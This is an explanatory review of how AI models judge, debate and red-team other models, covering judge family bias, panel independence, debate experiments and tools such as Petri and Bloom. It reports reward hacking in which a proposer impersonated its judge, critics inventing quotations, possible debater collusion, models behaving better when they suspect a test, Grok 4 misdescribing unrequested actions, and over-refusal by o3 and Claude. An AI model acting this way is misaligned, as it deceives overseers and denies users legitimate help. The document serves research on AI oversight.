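All four model families had an advantage with their own judge, averaging 6.7 points after a correction for answer quality. Without that correction, Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks fair, because the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The Yi judge gave its own family only half the wins, but that was still much more than the other judges gave it.

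The effect remained after accounting for people's verdicts on a subset of the comparisons. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. The judge assigned about twice as much probability to word fragments in a relative's answers as to those in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. This statistical association doesn't establish the cause. The 6.7-point estimate may also be too low, because judges reversed their choice in 55 percent of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted every reversal as a tie.

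Other studies differ on how common family bias is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges after accounting for quality, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight medical answers, including two from their own family. They placed those two 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, but some of that gap is self-preference, because one of the two was usually the judge's own answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how parts of a model work. The GPT judge gave GPT's descriptions lower scores than the Gemini judge did.

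### What a panel is worth

A simple formula shows how much a panel loses when its judges are wrong together. Give each judge a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' records. Then n judges are worth

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, five judges count as five independent judges. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more judges hardly helps, since the number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. The formula comes from survey statistics and describes how much noise averaging removes, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

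Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all have erred on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9 percent of the time. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 percent, and on two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel. (Finding the best judge requires ground truth, of course.)

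Choosing judges from different companies did not make them independent. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" were only disagreements with most people. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

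Newer models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Each model picked the winner 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

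### Skill against independence

The model least like the participant is often a weak judge. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66 percent of the time. The choice between a skilled judge similar to the participant and a less skilled, less similar one depends on which errors do more damage.

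Suppose a participant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A related judge misjudges 50 answers, accepting 40 of the wrong ones and rejecting 10 of the correct ones. An unrelated judge misjudges 150 answers at random, so it accepts about 15 of the wrong ones and rejects about 135 of the correct ones.

| | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 100 | At most about 15 of 100 |
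| Good answers rejected | 10 of 900 | About 135 of 900 |

Fifteen is an upper limit for a judge that commits to its own answer first, since its wrong answers won't always match the participant's.

The related judge is far more accurate overall but accepts more than twice as many wrong answers. The unrelated judge is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as rejecting a good one, which could easily be the case for a security flaw but probably not for a clumsy summary. The unrelated judge is also stronger as a training reward, with a gap J of 0.70 against 0.59 for the related one.

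Using both judges works better than using either alone. If a person reviews only the answers on which the judges disagree, about 185 of the 1,000, only 6 wrong answers get past both judges. That figure holds only if the unrelated judge's errors are random. Real judges err more on hard problems, where participants also make most of their mistakes, so more than 6 would get past both.

### Choosing judges in practice

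In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) recommend taking a majority vote among several judges and leaving out any that shares a lineage with the system under test. The results of Lu and colleagues support excluding related judges, but this only works if the lineage is known. The name of a model trained on GPT-4o's answers may not show that connection, and developers seldom publish their training data.

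Excluding judges from a participant's own model family can also distort a comparison, because participants then face different judges. In the study of circuit explanations, the GPT judge scored GPT's descriptions at 0.48 and Gemini's at 0.60, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58 and 0.67. Both judges scored Gemini clearly higher. If each judge had skipped its own family, GPT would have received 0.58 and Gemini 0.60, a difference of only 0.02. The researchers instead kept both judges and used the lower score for each example. In a head-to-head comparison, excluding judges from both participants' families avoids the problem.

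A second option is to reserve one model family for judging and keep it out of every system under test. Dietz and colleagues suggest this too, but warn that overlapping training data may let the bias persist. Because of preference leakage, a developer would also have to keep the reserved family's writing out of the training data. The product must not use the judge either. Dietz and colleagues reordered search systems' results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate relevance, and people found the new results better. But when Umbrela also did the grading, twelve systems scored above 0.95, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 when human assessors graded them.

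Mixed panels are easier to arrange, and adding weaker judges seems most useful where the strong ones are not much better. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, which were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On the 400 pairs where the leading models were very accurate, the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 harder pairs about safety, where those three averaged 71 percent, the mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the three models' majority vote.

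Panel members should also reach their verdicts separately. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that exchanging arguments with a critic made judges more sensitive to irrelevant features such as the order and length of the answers. A final judge that read several separate verdicts was less affected by these biases. Zhou's experiments showed that none of these measures protects a panel that also supplies the training reward.

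Hossain and colleagues recommend testing any panel on a small set of trusted examples to estimate both accuracy and shared errors. Low correlation alone is not a reliable sign of a good panel. When they altered the reference answers so that one group of judges failed together, the effective number appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority became less reliable. Known answers can also be used to correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's verdicts using a held-out set, which reduced its excess of errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points. The set needs to be large enough to measure shared errors precisely. A judge that is right 92 percent of the time makes only about eight errors in 100 examples, which is too few.

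## Does debate keep the debaters and the judge apart?

Developers who can't find an unrelated judge can instead give related models opposing goals. In AI debate, one copy of a model argues for an answer, another copy argues against it, and a person or a weaker model gives the verdict. The debaters have opposing incentives but the same knowledge and blind spots. How well debate works depends heavily on what the judge can check independently.

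### Two copies with opposite goals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly.

1. Two debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each towards whatever wins.

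The debaters learn through self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. After training, users need only the opening answer.

Suppose one copy argues that the date patch is correct. The other can win by exposing a fault, so it points to an interval that crosses the end of February 2100. The judge can then decide the debate by looking up one rule or running one test, without understanding the whole patch. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to confirm.

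The same narrowing can settle questions that are too large for the judge. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million and must also give the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 halvings, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

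Complexity theory shows how far this could go in principle. Let H be a fast and reliable judge and q the question.

- Without help, the judge can settle only what it can work out itself: H(q).
- With one debater, it can settle questions where some argument x holds up when checked: ∃x H(q, x).
- With two, it can demand an argument x that survives every reply y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

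The weak point is "every reply", because in a real debate one opponent has to find the reply that exposes the fault, and a copy of the proposer may be unable to. Suppose 20 of 100 patches are faulty, and the second copy detects the fault in 12 of them. In the other eight, both copies wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year. The second copy would gain by objecting, but it can't find a valid objection. The judge gets a weak challenge or none, and may conclude that the patch has passed a serious test.

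Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting the debaters choose which pixels to reveal raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters could not change the pixels, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate fails if debaters can lie about the evidence itself.

### Debates about a hidden text

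Early experiments with language models used a reading test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

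The main comparison was with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50 percent.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where nobody argued the other side.

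However, much of the benefit came from the quotation checker. AI judges did worse when they saw arguments without checked quotations, and best when they saw checked quotations without arguments. The debaters helped mainly by finding passages in a text the judge had never seen.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than having the judge answer alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after a debate than on its own.

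That study also tested a more realistic consultancy, in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges were about equally likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In the matching form of debate, they accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore comes from making judges more sceptical in general.

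### When self-preference cancels out

A judge model that overrates its own writing could distort a debate. Khan and colleagues note that this is not a problem in self-play, because the same model writes both sides. Suppose the judge's score for a side is the merit m of its argument plus a bonus b for familiar text. The difference between the two sides is then

(m₁ + b) − (m₂ + b) = m₁ − m₂,

and the bonus disappears. With merits of 6 and 7 and a bonus of 2, the scores are 8 and 9, and the better argument wins. If a different model writes the second argument and gets no bonus, the scores are 8 and 7, and the worse argument wins.

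The problem therefore returns when the debaters are different models and the judge is related to one of them. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. Changing the judge changed some of the rankings, but the researchers saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model. Kenton and colleagues suspected family bias in their 2024 tournament because both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Neither tournament was designed to measure this bias, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

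Even in self-play, the bonus cancels fully only if both sides get the same amount. A related judge may find a model's case more predictable when the model is defending the answer it would naturally give than when it is defending an answer it was told to defend. If the natural answer is wrong, this difference favours the wrong side.

Debate doesn't correct mistaken beliefs that the debaters and the judge share. A judge that wrongly believes 2100 is a leap year will side with whichever copy of the model argues that it is.

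### A critic and a judge that checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a design closer to ordinary review. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons, and a weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. The critic can agree with the proposer, so the game is not zero-sum. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

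The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones. The researchers also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
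|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None clear | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | None | 67% | 53% |

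In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while its false-negative rate barely changed. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

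The study can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairings and both conditions fail in the same two. A later paper by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds maths problems and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of judge capability. The two descriptions may be compatible, since the programming pairing that benefited also had the judge that solved the most problems on its own.

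In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could have got nearly the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict alone. The judge's checking added little here because the critic was honest, but it becomes important if the critic has a reason to mislead.

The debater models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly, so a second copy in a new role caught many of the proposer's errors. When the critic was wrong, though, it had usually endorsed a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one, as one would expect if the two copies share blind spots. Every judge also came from the same developer as its debaters, so the study can't show whether an unrelated critic would have found more errors.

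Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the pairings that benefited. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second consultant. This did not close the gap, so the benefit didn't come simply from generating more text. For grading finished work, one separate critique seems to be enough.

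### Training a critic to win

The critics in that study had nothing to gain from a false objection, but training rewards a critic for persuading the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent the collapse that often follows training against a single judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better.) They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both the proposer, which solved competition-style maths problems, and the critic, which attacked the solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5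 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right, and its weights stayed fixed.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to calculate the reward.

At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7 percent of new problems. A model trained with the judge alone reached 72.6 percent, and one trained on the known answers reached 77.3 percent. Debate therefore recovered

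(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7,

or about 45 percent of the gap. In absolute terms this is only two percentage points, and the more useful result is what happened later in training. Without a critic, the proposer began inserting comments in which it posed as the judge. Comments that impersonated another party appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's own written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

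But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. If the judge always sides with the critic, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn which are correct. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error.

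Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend the critic's one-sidedness by comparing the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. They accept a critic that lies if its attacks make the proposer's first answer more reliable, because only that answer will reach users. They were less happy with how the critic behaved in practice. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws.

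Instructions did little to restrain the critics. Some were prompted to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way, because they were rewarded only for objections that succeeded.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on known answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but progressed slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The judge responded to arguments too little or too inconsistently for the critic to learn well how to argue for the truth.

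The results with a weaker judge are less clear. The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Letting the proposer answer the critique, which had not helped the ordinary judge, then raised the accuracy of the reward almost to the level the ordinary judge reached with a single critique. But the extra round did not make the arguments more honest. The critic made up quotations from the solution, and the proposer replied with accusations and capital letters.

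In preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did not improve on the single judge. A fixed critic can keep making objections that the proposer has already learned to get past. A different model may still be worth using as the critic, but it probably has to train too, which takes more memory than training one shared model.

The separation of incentives is an assumption. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They hope training can start before this happens and make collusion unrewarding. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of the assumption by instructing both sides to mislead the weakened judge. The reward mostly overrode the instructions, and the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as without them, although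 the judge did worse. A learned tendency could be much harder to override than an instruction in a model's prompt.

### People correct themselves more than models do

Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, and people may use a debate differently from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges in experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft.

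People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Those who dealt with a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards that level. This explanation applies less to a second group, which read debates before holding a discussion, because it rose from 52 to 63 percent. However, that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

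The results for AI judges were mixed.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models were still far more accurate than people, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts. The contrast in the title is about correcting a mistaken view, and models that already got most answers right had little to correct.

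To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent. These figures are hard to compare with those for people. The researchers told the models to argue from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a judge that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction.

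Still, the overall pattern fits the earlier work, in which debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks and can evaluate. The small Gemma model may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, since they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

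Rhetoric can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or to emphasise the evidence that came first. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so arbitrary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training debaters to win would favour the rhetoric that is most effective at swaying judges.

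### What the judge has to bring

The judges in the detective study had not read the stories, so they could only weigh one account against another. Khan and colleagues' judges had not read their stories either, but they had quotations that a program had checked. Evidence that neither debater can alter may help a judge more than further rounds of argument. For the date patch, the judge could run the program with the date set to 28 February 2100 instead of reading two opinions about what it would do.

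The judge must also be able to test a specific claim, but it doesn't need to be able to solve the whole problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only about an eighth of the ARC puzzles on its own, yet it benefited greatly from a critic, because checking a proposed rule against a grid is much easier than finding the rule. This advantage disappears when checking is as hard as solving. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether a final answer was right, so even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem itself.

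Elasky and colleagues suggest testing these conditions before relying on debate. A developer can take problems with known answers, measure whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge alone, and read the judge's reasoning to see whether it verifies the critic's claims. For a system in training, testing the judge with an honest critic is too easy. The DeepMind critic conceded often early in training but hardly ever later, so if a judge passes with an early critic, the developer should also test it with a late one, on correct solutions that the critic is trying to make it reject.

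## Can a company's own models test and grade its new models?

Before releasing a new model, a company needs to find out how it will behave in situations that nobody has listed yet. There is no answer key for this, and staff can't test every situation by hand, so developers use other models to search for the new model's faults, a practice called AI-assisted red-teaming. The models that search and grade often come from the same company as the model under test, and the new model may even help maintain the software that runs the tests.

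### One audit from start to finish

The practice goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had a language model write test questions for a chatbot, and also trained models to write such questions through reinforcement learning, with a classifier supplying the reward.

Later tools simulate longer situations, with invented users, documents and software. The best-known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. An audit with Petri goes like this.

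1. A researcher writes a seed, which is a short description of something to explore.
2. An auditor model builds a situation from the seed, plays the user, and makes up the output of any software in the story.
3. The target, meaning the model under test, responds over many turns.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).
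5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

For example, a seed might tell the auditor to test whether the target hides bad news from a user in a hurry. The auditor plays a programmer who needs the date patch by this evening, and invents a test report that shows a failure for dates in 2100. If the target replies that every test passed, the judge should give it a high score for deception. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, the judge can score 38 such qualities from 1 to 10 and must cite specific messages to support each score.

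A companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a target model shows one chosen behaviour. It uses models in four stages to work out what the behaviour would look like, invent scenarios, play them out with the target and judge the results. The main figure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

Who fills these roles varies a good deal. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a more mixed cast.

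| Audit | Runs the conversations | Target | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's published benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 models from several developers | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Petri 2.0's published results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, separately | Models from several developers | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 |
| Example in the current Petri documentation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |

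Using a company's own models in these roles creates three separate risks. The auditor may share the target's blind spot and never test for the false report about the patch. The judge may read the false report and rate it as acceptable. If the target worked on the test software, the transcript may never reach the judge. A better judge doesn't help if the auditor never runs the test, and improving either model doesn't help if the software loses the result.

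### The case for using relatives

Related models are often the best testers a company has. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming steadily more cheerful, and tried to detect each oddity by comparing the instructed model with an ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, and neither it nor the judge could read the instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten oddities. When the researchers tried other models as testers on a few of the oddities, Opus 4.1 did best. With GPT-5 as the tester, the cheerful model scored about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points with other testers.

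The exception was self-promotion, where Bloom found no difference between the two models. When the researchers read the transcripts, they saw that the ordinary Claude model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to. An all-Claude set-up had therefore found a fault in Claude that the researchers hadn't planted.

The volume of work is another reason to use models for testing and grading. In Petri 2.0, two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated the four Bloom benchmarks in only a few days.

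A company can also use its own models to test a new one long before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes evaluations of many snapshots taken during training, including versions without safety training. Sending every snapshot to a competitor for testing would be slow and would reveal commercial secrets. A developer that refused to use related models would probably test less, and some of the faults that such testing catches would reach the public.

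### Faults that the tester shares

The cheerful model also shows that a clean audit can be misleading. An audit run by GPT-5 alone would have found almost nothing wrong with the model. GPT-5 was the tester from a different developer, and it was the one that missed the fault, so using another developer's model does not guarantee a better search.

But the experiment can't rule out shared blind spots, because the researchers had told the testers what to look for. A blind spot matters most when nobody has named the behaviour. Suppose the auditor and the target both consider it ordinary politeness to tell a customer that an untested patch is "done". The auditor then has no reason to build a scenario around this behaviour, or to press further if the target does it in passing.

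Human-written seeds reduce this risk because people decide what to look for. Petri 2.0 added 70 of them, on topics such as collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. But the auditor still fills in the details, and its choices can change what the test measures. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions about politics, GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's.

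A tester can also fail by revealing that it is running a test. A target that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being tested. Petri 2.0 therefore added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Across Claude models, the classifier and more realistic seeds together produced a median drop of 47.3 percent in the rate at which the models mentioned being tested.

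The revised scenarios were more realistic, but they made low scores harder to interpret. The opportunity to misbehave came later and among more routine material, and some targets overlooked it. A low score can therefore mean that the target missed the opportunity rather than declined it.

More recent changes replace invented material with material from real products. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from working products. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but most audits were still recognisable as tests. The rate at which targets cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits of that behaviour. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has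 an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside a real product such as Claude Code, with that product's instructions and tools.

### Does the judge excuse its relatives?

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had a range of models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. (A rank correlation of 1 means two judges put the transcripts in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where Opus 4.1's scores differed widely from the human ones.

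The comparison slightly favours Claude, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that these two Claude models made. GPT-5 might have done better with instructions tuned to its own mistakes. GPT-5's scores also varied more than Claude's when it judged the same transcript repeatedly, but this doesn't show that Claude is the fairer judge, since a biased judge can also be consistent.

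A high correlation can't rule out family bias either. If a judge scored every Claude transcript one point too low for misconduct, the order of the 40 transcripts would hardly change, but the headline figure could change a lot because it depends on a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 7, and that out of 100 conversations, 8 deserve exactly 7 and another 10 deserve 8 or more. A fair judge would report misconduct in 18 percent of conversations, while a judge that is one point too lenient would report 10 percent.

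The concern is reasonable, since *Play Favorites* found family bias in both GPT and Claude judges. Petri 2.0 limits the effect by using three judges from three developers. If each judge scored models from its own family 0.06 too low on Petri's scale from 0 to 1, the average score for a Claude, GPT or Gemini model would be 0.02 too low. When the judges are equally biased, as in this example, the error cancels out in comparisons among these three families. But it still makes all three look slightly safer than they are, and gives them an advantage over a family with no judge on the panel, such as Grok.

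In the published results, Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Family bias is unlikely to explain this, because Anthropic staff read the transcripts and repeatedly saw Grok 4 take actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribe them. A slight bias matters more when two models' results are close. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and were about level, and in Petri's first release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had beaten GPT-5 only narrowly.

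Anthropic published no direct test of family bias with the Petri 2.0 results, although the audit produced the data for one. All three judges scored every transcript, so researchers could compare the scores each model family received from its own judge with those from the other two, as Awuni and colleagues did for ordinary answers.

Anthropic tests its models for a related fault. In Bloom's self-preference benchmark, a model chooses the best of several options, one of which is labelled as its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models, as it had been in Anthropic's earlier test. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less, mostly because it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. That is encouraging, but an audit transcript doesn't necessarily carry such a label, and a judge that doesn't notice a conflict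 of interest can't decline because of it.

The people who read the transcripts mostly read those the judge has flagged, so they guard against false alarms more than against leniency. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts show real misconduct, and the judge flags 30 of those along with 10 harmless ones. Readers who check all 40 will find the 10 false alarms but none of the 20 cases the judge missed. If they also read 100 of the other 960 at random, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, which would be enough to show that the judge is missing misconduct.

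In May 2026, Anthropic gave development of Petri, its AI testing tool, to a nonprofit that builds evaluation software (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted the results to look neutral to the rest of the industry. It no longer decides on the standard seeds and scoring instructions, but whoever runs an audit still chooses the auditor and the judge. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and when it runs those audits, it makes that choice itself.

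### When Anthropic and OpenAI swapped models

In the summer of 2025, the two companies each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, and they published their results together in August.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with serious misuse, including requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, which is some evidence against a strong bias toward its own models in its testing. But o3 refused too many requests, and heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic on "self-serving hallucinations" by o3. Models from both companies sometimes endorsed harmful decisions by simulated users.

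OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in its tests for made-up facts. Declining avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to get around their safety training, but they matched or beat OpenAI's models at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude Opus 4 did worse on tests of scheming when it reasoned first.

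It is hard to tell how much of this was new to each company. OpenAI said its own tests had already shown the strength of its reasoning models, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. It singled out the scenarios as new, since some covered whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour, which were outside its usual priorities. Anthropic said it had learned about the limits of its own models from OpenAI's findings, and had improved its tools by testing another company's models. Outsiders gained more, because they could read a competitor's account of each company's products.

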